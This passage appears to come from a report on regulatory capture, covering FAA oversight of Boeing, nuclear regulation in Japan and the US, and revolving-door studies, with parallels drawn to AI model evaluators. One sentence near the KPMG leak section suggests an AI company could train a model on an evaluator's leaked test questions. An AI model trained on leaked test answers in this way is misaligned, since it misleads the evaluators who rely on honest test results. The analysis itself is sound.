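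The alternating weeks were a sensible test because they let the FAA compare two overseers on similar aircraft. The FAA found comparable production quality in its own weeks and Boeing's, which is evidence that Boeing's designees could match government inspectors, and the decision may well have been right. But the FAA announced the result without publishing the figures, and Boeing knew throughout that its authority depended on the outcome. The test also can't show how designees will behave once the FAA has stopped checking every other week.

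Boeing also paid a $3.1 million fine over 737 production and safety violations, but the payment was not initially disclosed (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). When the FAA proposed the fine in 2025, one of its allegations was that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to sign off on a MAX that the designee thought did not meet the standards. In November 2026, the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*).

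### How long did each repair last?

Counting the years from each repair to the next official finding of weak oversight gives a rough measure of speed. The table includes only findings that cover at least part of the period after the repair.

| Repair | Next official finding | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Congress removes the duty to promote aviation, October 1996 | Inconsistent airline inspections, April 2002 | 5.5 |
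| FAA promises stronger national oversight of inspections, April 2002 | Inspectors missed 26% of planned inspections, June 2005 | 3.2 |
| FAA accepts most recommendations after Southwest, June 2008 | Poor monitoring of designees, June 2011 | 3.0 |
| Inspector general recommends better oversight of delegation, June 2011 | No sound method for setting staff numbers, October 2015 | 4.3 |
| Boeing settlement bars its top delegation managers from advocating for the company, December 2015 | International review of the 737 MAX, October 2019 | 3.8 |
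| FAA opens an office to oversee delegation, March 2019 | Designees not adequately independent, February 2021 | 2.0 |
| Congress passes the certification reform law, December 2020 | Ineffective oversight of Boeing's production, October 2024 | 3.8 |
| FAA limits production after the door-plug accident, January 2024 | The same October 2024 audit | 0.7 |

The median is three and a half years, but this doesn't measure how long an honest regulator takes to become captured. Auditors look for faults and usually find some, and many of these audits began only because of an accident or a request from Congress. An audit also takes time, so the weakness is older than the finding. In several cases the repair probably never worked, rather than working at first and then wearing off. The last row is especially weak evidence, because much of what the auditors examined happened before the accident.

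The result also depends on how closely the finding has to match the repair. Southwest is the best case for a strict comparison because auditors returned to the same airline. They began a new review in June 2018, after an engine failure killed a passenger, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Oversight of Southwest Airlines* (2018). In their February 2020 report, almost twelve years after the first, they found that designees had approved 71 second-hand aircraft from summary paperwork on the day the airline submitted it, according to AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk*. The FAA later confirmed a "cozy" relationship between its senior leaders and Southwest's chief executive from 2018 to 2020, according to AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines*.

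The fixes to the FAA's oversight of Southwest therefore lasted at most twelve years, and the relationship had probably gone wrong again by year ten. The FAA's wider history looks more like Weingast's political cycles than a steady decline with age. Congress and the agency tightened oversight after the disasters of 1996, 2018–19 and 2024, and the agency returned work to the industry when flying seemed safe.

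## Did separating nuclear safety from nuclear promotion protect the regulators?

When Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, the same staff kept dealing with the same airlines. Nuclear power is a better test of separation because two governments put safety and promotion in different organisations. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs until a 1974 law abolished it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Department of Energy now handles promotion (The Washington Times, 2011). Japan kept its main safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry until after the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

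### How a double mandate bends decisions

An agency that must both promote nuclear power and keep it safe has to trade one duty against the other whenever a safety measure costs money. Any sensible regulator weighs costs. The problem is that the costs of a safety measure are certain and immediate, whereas its benefits are accidents that don't happen.

Suppose shutting a reactor early for an inspection would cost $30 million in lost electricity and remove a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $50 billion. On average the inspection is worth $50 million, so the public should want it. But officials whose superiors judge them on electricity output, and who expect to change jobs before any accident, may count only half of that benefit. They would then value the inspection at $25 million, less than it costs, and leave the reactor running even if no company bribed them or asked them to.

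A regulator that considers only safety can make the opposite mistake. If the chance of an accident were one in 10,000, the $30 million inspection would be worth only $5 million, but the regulator might order it anyway because somebody else pays. Separation may therefore replace one bias with another, which is roughly what American critics of the NRC now say has happened.

A double mandate also makes old mistakes harder to correct, because a ministry that has spent years telling the public its reactors are safe will find it awkward to announce that they need rebuilding.

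### Japan before Fukushima

Japan created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission to investigate. The commission had the power to request documents and interviewed more than 1,000 people. In July 2012 it called the disaster man-made and blamed regulatory capture. Its chairman later discussed the findings in Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), an article in *Examining Regulatory Capture*.

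The best-documented example concerns earthquakes. Japan tightened its seismic guidelines in 2006, and NISA told the utilities to check their existing plants against them. In 2009 the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), submitted interim reports showing that four of its reactors had very limited seismic protection. TEPCO then decided internally to postpone the final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing, but it tacitly accepted the delay and left the work to TEPCO's discretion. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had not reinforced units 1 to 3.

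NISA also could not legally make old reactors meet new standards, because no ministry or regulator had ever introduced a rule requiring it. The utilities opposed new requirements through their trade association because they worried that stricter rules would interrupt their operations and weaken their position in lawsuits.

The missing reinforcement may not have caused the meltdowns. The commission thought the earthquake might have damaged unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, but Kurokawa and Ninomiya concede that the evidence was indirect, and TEPCO blamed the tsunami. The rules on power cuts mattered more, because the reactors melted down after losing the electricity that ran their cooling. Japan's 1977 guide asked designers to allow for a blackout of about 30 minutes. In 1988 the United States required its plants to withstand longer blackouts, and all the plants became able to last more than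 four hours. According to *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, Japanese regulators discussed a similar change but left it to the companies, partly because Japan's power grid was so reliable.

That was a respectable argument, but the regulators did not arrive at it independently. The Diet commission found that the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote the safety guidelines, had asked the utilities to draft the reasons it need not consider a long blackout. The Diet commission also found that NISA had learned of emergency measures the NRC ordered after the attacks of September 2001 and had not passed them on to the utilities. Both failures reflect a dependence on the companies' expertise, since a regulator that cannot judge a technical question tends to let the companies answer it.

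The movement of officials into industry, known in Japan as *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), gets more attention, but the evidence that it changed decisions is weaker. The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011) reports METI's own count that 68 of its former elite officials had taken top positions at 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, and that 13 held senior posts at the time. That is a little over one official a year from the whole ministry, not just NISA. The count shows that the ministry and the utilities were close, but not that any inspector treated a plant leniently in the hope of a job.

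NISA meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than the FAA does. The public interest was specific (reinforce the plant), the decisions went against it, and the industry had lobbied for leniency. NISA is therefore a case of capture, but one in which the government already wanted much the same thing as the industry. Before the accident, the government planned to raise nuclear power's share of Japan's energy from a third to a half, according to Claims Journal (2012).

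Kurokawa and Ninomiya write that dependence on the industry's interests was built into both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission from the start, so the ten years between NISA's creation and the accident don't show how long an independent agency takes to lose its independence. It is also harder to blame NISA's position inside METI, because the Commission's guidelines were just as lenient even though it was outside the ministry, in the Cabinet Office.

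### The NRC after 1974

The NRC opened in January 1975, staffed mostly by regulators from the former Atomic Energy Commission. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission reported that October that some of the old promotional outlook survived at the NRC, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

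The Kemeny Commission cited a near miss in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The same sequence wrecked the Three Mile Island reactor eighteen months later. The NRC had known about the first event but had not warned other plants. This evidence suggests that the agency failed mostly because it handled information badly and was preoccupied with licensing, not because of capture or political control. The outlook it had inherited resembles Kwak's cultural capture, but it came from the government's earlier policy rather than from anything the companies had done since the split.

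The NRC's most disputed decision was also about Davis-Besse. Tubes pass through the steel lid of the vessel that holds the reactor's fuel, and the cooling water inside contains boric acid, which corrodes steel if it leaks. After another plant found cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked operators in August 2001 to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it was due to shut the reactor for refuelling anyway.

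NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later, the official in charge of reactor regulation accepted a compromise shutdown date of 16 February. In early March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge.

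The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also thought staff had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The commissioners were furious. In their reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), they rejected four of Bell's five findings and accepted part of the fifth, that staff had documented the decision too late and had not fully understood the company's safeguards.

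Meserve, the NRC's chairman, made some good points. The August notice had explicitly allowed companies to justify a later date. The relevant experts had all agreed that the extra weeks posed no significant safety concern, and the cracks in the tubes turned out to be about as bad as they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the hole in the lid, so judging the decision by it was unfair.

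*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, weakens the most important of these arguments. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate of the risk of letting the reactor run was flawed and too low. Even that estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance specifically for shutdown decisions, and it took more than a year to publish its reasons. GAO said the records didn't contain enough information to tell whether the decision was wrong.

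GAO had a different explanation for why the NRC missed the corrosion. Resident inspectors, who work at a plant for a limited number of years, had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but they did not realise what this meant and so did not fully report it. During the same years the NRC rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that the NRC later admitted to "an institutional failure" over its work during the plant's April 2000 refuelling. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information and agreed to pay $28 million.

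The missed corrosion was therefore a failure of skill, made worse by deception. The delayed shutdown is closer to capture, since the NRC gave FirstEnergy about half of the extra time it asked for, despite a risk estimate that weighed against the extension. But one decision is not a lasting shift, and FirstEnergy made its request through a channel that the NRC had opened.

Bell also noted that by 2001, one of the NRC's official performance goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden" on the companies it licensed. He thought the delay was consistent with this goal and contrary to the purpose of the August notice. Meserve replied that safety always came first. Either way, the NRC now had a second goal that could conflict with safety, even though its founders had given it no role in promoting nuclear power and it had not merged with any other agency.

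### Did the split make the difference?

The political scientist Christopher Carrigan is the leading sceptic about splitting agencies after disasters. His *Structured to Fail?* (2017) examined three crises that commentators had blamed on regulators' mixed missions: the financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and Fukushima. Carrigan disputed this explanation and argued that combining missions is sometimes better than separating them, because the two jobs need the same information and have to be coordinated.

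Carrigan's main case was the US agency that leased offshore oil fields, collected the royalties and regulated drilling safety. Critics said that its interest in revenue had corrupted its safety work. Carrigan replied that presidents, Congress and much of the public had wanted more offshore oil, and that the agency had responded to that demand. If he is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same demand. Much the same could be true of Japan, where national energy policy depended on building reactors.

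*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a later article by Carrigan, gives less support to mixed missions. It compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those running more programmes performed worse. This seemed to be mainly because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people, for example by helping a company with one programme and policing it with another. This fairly describes the Atomic Energy Commission and METI.

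The two findings are compatible. Giving one agency both promotion and safety can do harm, and separating them can still achieve less than hoped if the politics and the shortage of expertise don't change. Splits also tend to follow accidents, when public attention is high and governments are also changing rules and budgets, so the new structure may explain little of a regulator's later improvement.

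Meltdowns are too rare for accident records to show whether separation protected the regulators. A country with 50 reactors, each with a one-in-3,000 chance of melting down in any year, should expect one meltdown every 60 years. If separation halved the risk, the country should expect one every 120 years, and no government will wait that long for the result. Three Mile Island came four years after the American split, so someone judging naively by accidents would call the split a failure.

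Comparing the rules that regulators wrote for similar reactors is more informative. Japan and the United States both ran light-water reactors, and several of those at Fukushima were American designs. After 1988 the American regulator, which was separate from nuclear promotion, required protection against long blackouts, the hazard that later destroyed the Fukushima plant. Japan's regulators, which were close to the ministry promoting nuclear power, did not. This favours separation, but it is weak evidence because it concerns one rule in two countries with different power grids.

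### Japan's second attempt

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both Japanese safety bodies in September 2012. It has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI. Japan barred most NRA officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the NRA gained the power, which NISA had lacked, to make old reactors meet new standards.

Kurokawa and Ninomiya dismissed all this in 2018 as "cosmetic changes". They complained that the Diet had hardly monitored the NRA, and that the lower house had called the commission's members to only one hearing since their report. They also cited a January 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose leader said that Japanese inspectors should be able to go anywhere in any plant at any time. Kurokawa was not a neutral observer, because he was judging how well the government had followed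 his own commission's advice, but the criticism of inspections was specific and came from outsiders. In 2020, Japan introduced an inspection system that gave inspectors freer access.

The NRA's handling of falsified data suggests it was more independent than Kurokawa and Ninomiya gave it credit for. In 2020 it discovered that Japan Atomic Power, the owner of the Tsuruga plant, had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from beneath a reactor, which were evidence on whether an active fault ran under the site. The NRA suspended its review twice. In November 2024 it refused to let the reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault, its first outright refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. NISA, by contrast, had given TEPCO more time when TEPCO did not deliver its seismic report.

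The second case is more mixed. In January 2026 the NRA halted its review of two reactors at the Hamaoka plant, after Chubu Electric admitted that it may have chosen earthquake data that understated the danger. The NRA responded firmly, but it had learned of the problem from a whistleblower rather than its own checks, which shows that even a quite independent regulator may still have to take a company's data on trust.

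Japan's nuclear regulator may be growing close to industry again through staffing. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, found that the number of staff on loan to the NRA from private companies had risen significantly since 2012. Some came from the utilities it regulates or their subcontractors, and worked in licensing departments and regional offices. The rules forbid staff on loan to handle their own company's business. CNIC concedes that they are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 staff and does not identify any decision that they influenced, so the loans are a risk to the NRA's independence but not yet evidence that it has weakened.

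The clearest pressure on the NRA has come from the government. In 2023 ministers wanted to let reactors run for more than 60 years, and the NRA agreed to give up the operating limit in its own law and let METI's legislation govern operating periods instead. One of the five commissioners voted against the change, arguing that no new safety finding justified it, and another complained about working to a timetable set outside the agency. This looks like political control, a little over ten years after the NRA began.

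### America puts promotion back

In the United States, Congress began to blur the 1974 division with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power's benefits unnecessarily. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), under which the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The order aims to quadruple nuclear capacity, from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

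The order instructed the NRC to:

- decide applications to build and operate a reactor within 18 months, with caps on the fees it can recover as a penalty for lateness;
- rewrite its regulations together with the White House budget office and the government efficiency team, DOGE;
- cut staff overall, though it could add some in areas such as licensing new reactors;
- reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk;
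- shrink its independent expert committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum.

According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and the agency guards against remote risks while ignoring the harms of doing without nuclear power. This alleged bias is the opposite of the one that separation was meant to correct. But the figure exaggerates the NRC's part in the decline in new reactors, since American utilities had largely stopped ordering them for economic reasons.

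In June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman. The 1974 law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said the president had given no cause. Another order from February 2025 extended White House review of new regulations to independent agencies, and a rule the NRC completed in October 2026 cites it.

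That rule also reconnects the NRC to the promoters. Under the order, the NRC was not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already addressed when testing a reactor design. The final version is more cautious, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Companies may use the departments' test data, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and point out any differences in design or site that could affect safety. The rule's effect will depend on how hard NRC reviewers feel able to question the departments' results.

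Other changes followed quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal published that summer as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Newsroom America reported that in October the NRC shortened contested licensing hearings to about a year in most cases. In November the NRC limited its expert committee largely to new kinds of reactor and significant safety questions. The committee's chairman supported the change in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A body of part-time experts may well do better work on fewer problems, but it will also have fewer chances to notice a problem that nobody had thought was new.

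On present evidence, the changes since 2025 are a form of political control. An elected president gave the instructions openly and removed a commissioner. Reactor companies will benefit, and the industry supported the 2024 law, but describing the changes as industry capture would require evidence that companies shaped the order's terms.

The 1974 law separated the NRC from the organisation that promoted nuclear power, but the president still appointed the heads of both. A president's power over a regulator is not always bad for safety. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will, because it thought nobody was really in charge.

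## Do staff who expect to work for industry go easy on it?

Former officials went to work for both Southwest and Japan's utilities, but that doesn't show that anyone went easy on a company in the hope of a job. Testing for this requires records of individual decisions, which researchers have found mainly in patents and finance.

Government staff often go on to work in industry. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one person in a top post who had worked for a US executive agency. They also cite figures showing that 15 of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs for the Food and Drug Administration later worked or consulted for drug companies, and that 38% of insurance commissioners moved into the insurance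 industry when their terms ended.

### What the theories predict

People often suspect that officials go easy on firms to get jobs there. This would not require an explicit deal, because someone who will soon ask a firm for work has a reason not to annoy it. If this is right, officials who later leave for industry should be more lenient before they go, especially toward the firm that hires them and when it has vacancies.

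Two economic models from 1995, one by Yeon-Koo Che and one by David Salant, imply that regulators who plan to leave for industry should be stricter than those who stay. Firms want competent people, and a regulator can show competence by being hard to fool. A less flattering version of this argument, called "regulatory schooling", is that officials favour complicated rules because they can later sell their knowledge of them.

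Firms may also hire former regulators to reduce their own risk. If that is their motive, a firm should become safer after the hire, and there is no reason to expect regulators to do it favours beforehand.

Officials seem to value their options outside government. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found federal staff bunched just below the salary that triggers limits on their later jobs, mostly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. But this bunching doesn't show how they try to improve those options.

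An official can also be tough in general but lenient with the one company she hopes to join. A study that compares officials who leave with those who stay will detect the toughness. To detect the leniency, it has to compare how the same official treats different firms.

### Evidence that leavers are tougher

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, loses many of its lawyers to private practice. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of its lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. In cases where the SEC collected damages, these lawyers won more than their colleagues did. But they were no more likely than their colleagues to bring in criminal prosecutors or to charge the chief executive.

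The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in how often firms did this work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher chance of a charge against the chief executive. But on certain measures, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

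The study could examine only cases that the SEC had filed. A lawyer who wanted to favour a company could do so more discreetly by dropping the investigation, because the SEC does not publish those decisions. deHaan also told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that ambitious lawyers may have picked the cases that looked easiest to win.

Another reason not to generalise from these lawyers is that their future employers were law firms that defend clients against the SEC. Those firms get more work when the SEC is aggressive, so a tough SEC lawyer was not harming the people who might hire her. A tester who hopes to join an AI company would harm that prospective employer by writing a damaging report about it.

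The evidence on bank regulators is less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. It compares their job moves from 1988 to 2013 with the number of severe orders against banks in each state. When enforcement was heavy, many more people joined the regulators, and slightly more left for the private sector. If regulators got private-sector jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at those times.

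Lucca and colleagues rightly call this evidence "admittedly naïve". They did not link any departing regulator to her own decisions. A bank in trouble with its regulator needs people who understand the rules, so it might hire former regulators whether they had been strict or lenient.

*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) studied the heads of 50 US agencies from 2000 to 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% went there afterwards. Under "revolving-door" heads, agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year, and the dollar value of those actions was 486% higher. Both figures are adjusted for differences between agencies and between years.

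These are the largest effects in any of the studies, but they are weak evidence of how the prospect of a future job affects regulators. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) defines a revolving-door regulator as someone who worked in the private sector both before and after the post. Earlier business experience could therefore explain the strictness just as well as ambition. Agency heads also inherit investigations from their predecessors, and a few very large settlements can dominate a dollar total.

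The risk-reduction theory has some support from finance. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after such a hire, the firm's risk fell and its risk management became more active. They found little direct evidence of favours in the frequency of regulatory action or the size of fines.

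The evidence from government contracts is more mixed. Emery and Faccio found that a firm was 74–87% more likely to win a contract from an agency after hiring someone who had left that agency within the past two years than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring people who had left earlier brought no such benefit, which suggests that firms hired former officials for their current knowledge or contacts. But firms were already 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire, which is consistent with officials doing favours for future employers. Firms were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate contracts after hiring a former official, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger.

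### Evidence of favours to future employers

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, examined about 1.02 million patent applications. Law firms file most applications on inventors' behalf and also hire patent examiners, usually at higher pay. The researchers could therefore compare how an examiner treated the firm that later hired her with how she treated everyone else.

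Their model, slightly simplified, is

y = θx + m

where y is how generously an examiner treats a firm, x is how much she wants to work there, and m is what she thinks its application deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that x and m may rise together. An examiner who happens to receive excellent applications from a firm may grant more of them and also come to admire the firm, without doing it any favours.

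Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower figures come from comparisons within the same examiner and the same firm's record. Several further results make an innocent explanation hard to sustain:

- The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialised unit, so examiners could not simply choose the easy ones.
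- Examiners were also generous to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points in the most demanding comparison. They might have worked for those firms too.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where people often want to live. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
- Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

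The citations are the most important evidence, because better applications should have produced better patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone struck a deal, and social norms could have the same effect as one.

They also found that patents granted by these examiners received 6% to 9% more citations overall than patents granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may well have been better at the job, except when a future employer was involved. Chicago Booth describes a similar pattern among credit-rating analysts. Those hired by investment banks were generally more accurate than their peers but less accurate about the banks they joined, although there were few such cases.

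Approvals of genetically modified crops are a closer parallel to product testing. *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* (Katic, 2015), which covers the US Department of Agriculture from 1995 to 2010, found that companies got more favourable outcomes while an official they later hired still worked there. The advantage disappeared once the official joined the company, which is when any benefit from the official's expertise should have appeared. However, companies with poor regulatory records were more likely to recruit officials, so part of the improvement may have been recovery from a bad period.

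### Staff who arrive from industry

Past jobs can affect decisions as well. SEC accountants review companies' financial statements, and most used to work for one of the four big audit firms. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) covers more than 19,000 reviews by over 250 of these accountants. Teams that included a former employee of the company's auditor were about 30% less likely to catch errors that the company later had to correct. They also made fewer accounting comments and pushed back less when companies replied.

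The gap looks wider in the published version of the study. According to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, teams with a connected reviewer caught 16% to 19% of known errors, compared with 32% for teams without one.

The reviewers were judging their old employer's clients, not the employer itself. Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight*, stresses that they had no personal or financial stake in the result. The bias therefore resembles Kwak's cultural capture more than a trade of leniency for jobs. The timing also supports this reading, because the effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years and then faded, whereas a reviewer seeking a job should become more lenient as her departure approaches.

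This is the reverse of drift, because the same person becomes more independent with time. A new regulator staffed from industry may therefore be most sympathetic to industry at the start. The finding may not hold for every job. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

### The KPMG leak

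Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Nearly half of the audits it inspected in 2013 at KPMG, one of the big four accounting firms, were deficient, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*.

In 2015, thirteen years after the PCAOB was created, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor who copied confidential inspection material before he left. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* uses his testimony to describe his first week at KPMG. Over lunch on the first day, KPMG executives pressed him about the PCAOB's inspection plans. On the second day, a senior executive told him to remember who paid him. On the fourth day, Sweet told his new boss that he knew which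 audits the PCAOB would inspect that year, and the boss came to his office that evening to ask for the list.

Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, gave Sweet confidential information and then joined him at KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, sent Holder the list of inspections planned for 2016. KPMG staff then reviewed the audits on the list, according to a 2018 SEC order. The DI Wire's *SEC Charges Former KPMG and PCAOB Employees in Audit Leak* reports the SEC's allegation that the leaks let KPMG staff revise their paperwork to avoid bad findings. The Justice Department's *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced* dates the scheme to 2015 through 2017.

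KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019 for using leaked PCAOB data and for cheating on internal training exams (SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019)). In March 2019 a jury had convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a KPMG partner, but in December 2023 an appeals court sent the case back for dismissal. Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* explains that the court had ruled in another case that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans was not "property" for the purposes of the fraud charges, and the government conceded the point. A judge also threw out the convictions of Holder, Sweet and two others, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*. The appeals ruling was about what counts as property and did not find that the leak hadn't happened.

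One known leak cannot show how quickly regulators lose their independence, and earlier leaks may have gone unnoticed. But the case shows a kind of favour that studies of regulators' decisions would miss. KPMG knew which audits would be inspected and tidied them up beforehand, so even an honest inspector would have found fewer faults. An AI company that obtained an evaluator's private test questions could do much the same by training its model on the answers.

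The PCAOB's results are still hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes the big four's recent improvement as astonishing. It gives two possible explanations, that the firms have got better or that a deregulatory SEC has brought the PCAOB under its control, but describes any answer as speculative. If the SEC is responsible, that would be political control, unless the audit firms were behind the SEC's actions.

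### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the SEC and agency-head studies compare officials who left with other officials, while the patent study compares how the same examiner treated different firms.

The kind of work matters too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door is not a single practice, and a simple inequality shows one way in which context could matter. Suppose a strict decision gives an official a reputation worth S to her career if prospective employers notice it, which happens with probability v. The decision also costs her goodwill worth F at the firm concerned. Strictness then helps her career when

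vS > F

If S is 50, F is 20 and v is 0.8, the reputation is worth 40 on average. That is more than F, so she gains from being strict. If v is 0.2, the reputation is worth only 10 on average, and she does better by letting the matter go.

SEC lawyers who win large damages do so in public, under their own names. Patent examiners get little public credit for being strict, because their rejections attract little outside attention. The supervisor's approval is mostly a "rubber stamp", according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, and the law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter, so it knows whom to blame for a rejection.

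This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Lucca and colleagues cite earlier research in which state bank regulators lost more staff to the private sector when they gave banks harsher ratings, although those ratings are confidential. The banks do see them, so perhaps staff need to impress only the firms they deal with. Wollmann suggested another explanation to Chicago Booth, that rating agencies, unlike government offices, have to protect their reputation to stay in business. That might explain why credit analysts do well overall, but not why SEC lawyers do.

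Model evaluation involves both kinds of work. A researcher who publishes a striking demonstration of a dangerous capability can build a reputation that may make AI companies want to hire her. But outsiders can't easily see many of the choices that determine whether she finds the danger, such as how many ways she tries to draw out the capability, whether she reruns a test that gave an odd result, and whether she calls the evidence worrying or inconclusive. This part of evaluation is more like patent examination, and it probably matters more than how she writes the report once the finding is clear.

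The small number of AI companies makes this worse. A patent examiner's future employer files only a small share of the applications she sees, so leniency toward it would affect little of her work. A tester who deals with five companies and hopes to join one may have a personal interest in a fifth of her work, or in all of it if she would accept an offer from any of the five. But testers usually work in teams, and a colleague with no plans to leave may object to a lenient conclusion. The patent figures are therefore a reason to expect bias in the same direction among testers, but not necessarily of the same size.

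### What a hiring boom changes

Regulators lose more staff when the industry is doing well. In Lucca and colleagues' data, an average of about 3.5% of the sample moved from a bank regulator to the private sector each year outside recessions in the 1990s, with a peak of 5%. The rate among serving regulators was higher, because the sample includes people who had not yet joined a regulator or had already left. Before the financial crisis, the exit rate fell by about 1.35 percentage points around recessions.

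Stays also became shorter. On the study's fitted trend, about 88% of people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. If people leave at a steady rate, about 4% of the earlier recruits would leave each year, and half would be gone after roughly 16 years. For the later recruits, about 14% would leave each year, and half would be gone in less than five years. The study may somewhat exaggerate the change, since people who joined in 1988 had more time to drop a brief early job from their CVs. Staff with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others, a large difference given the median stay of six years.

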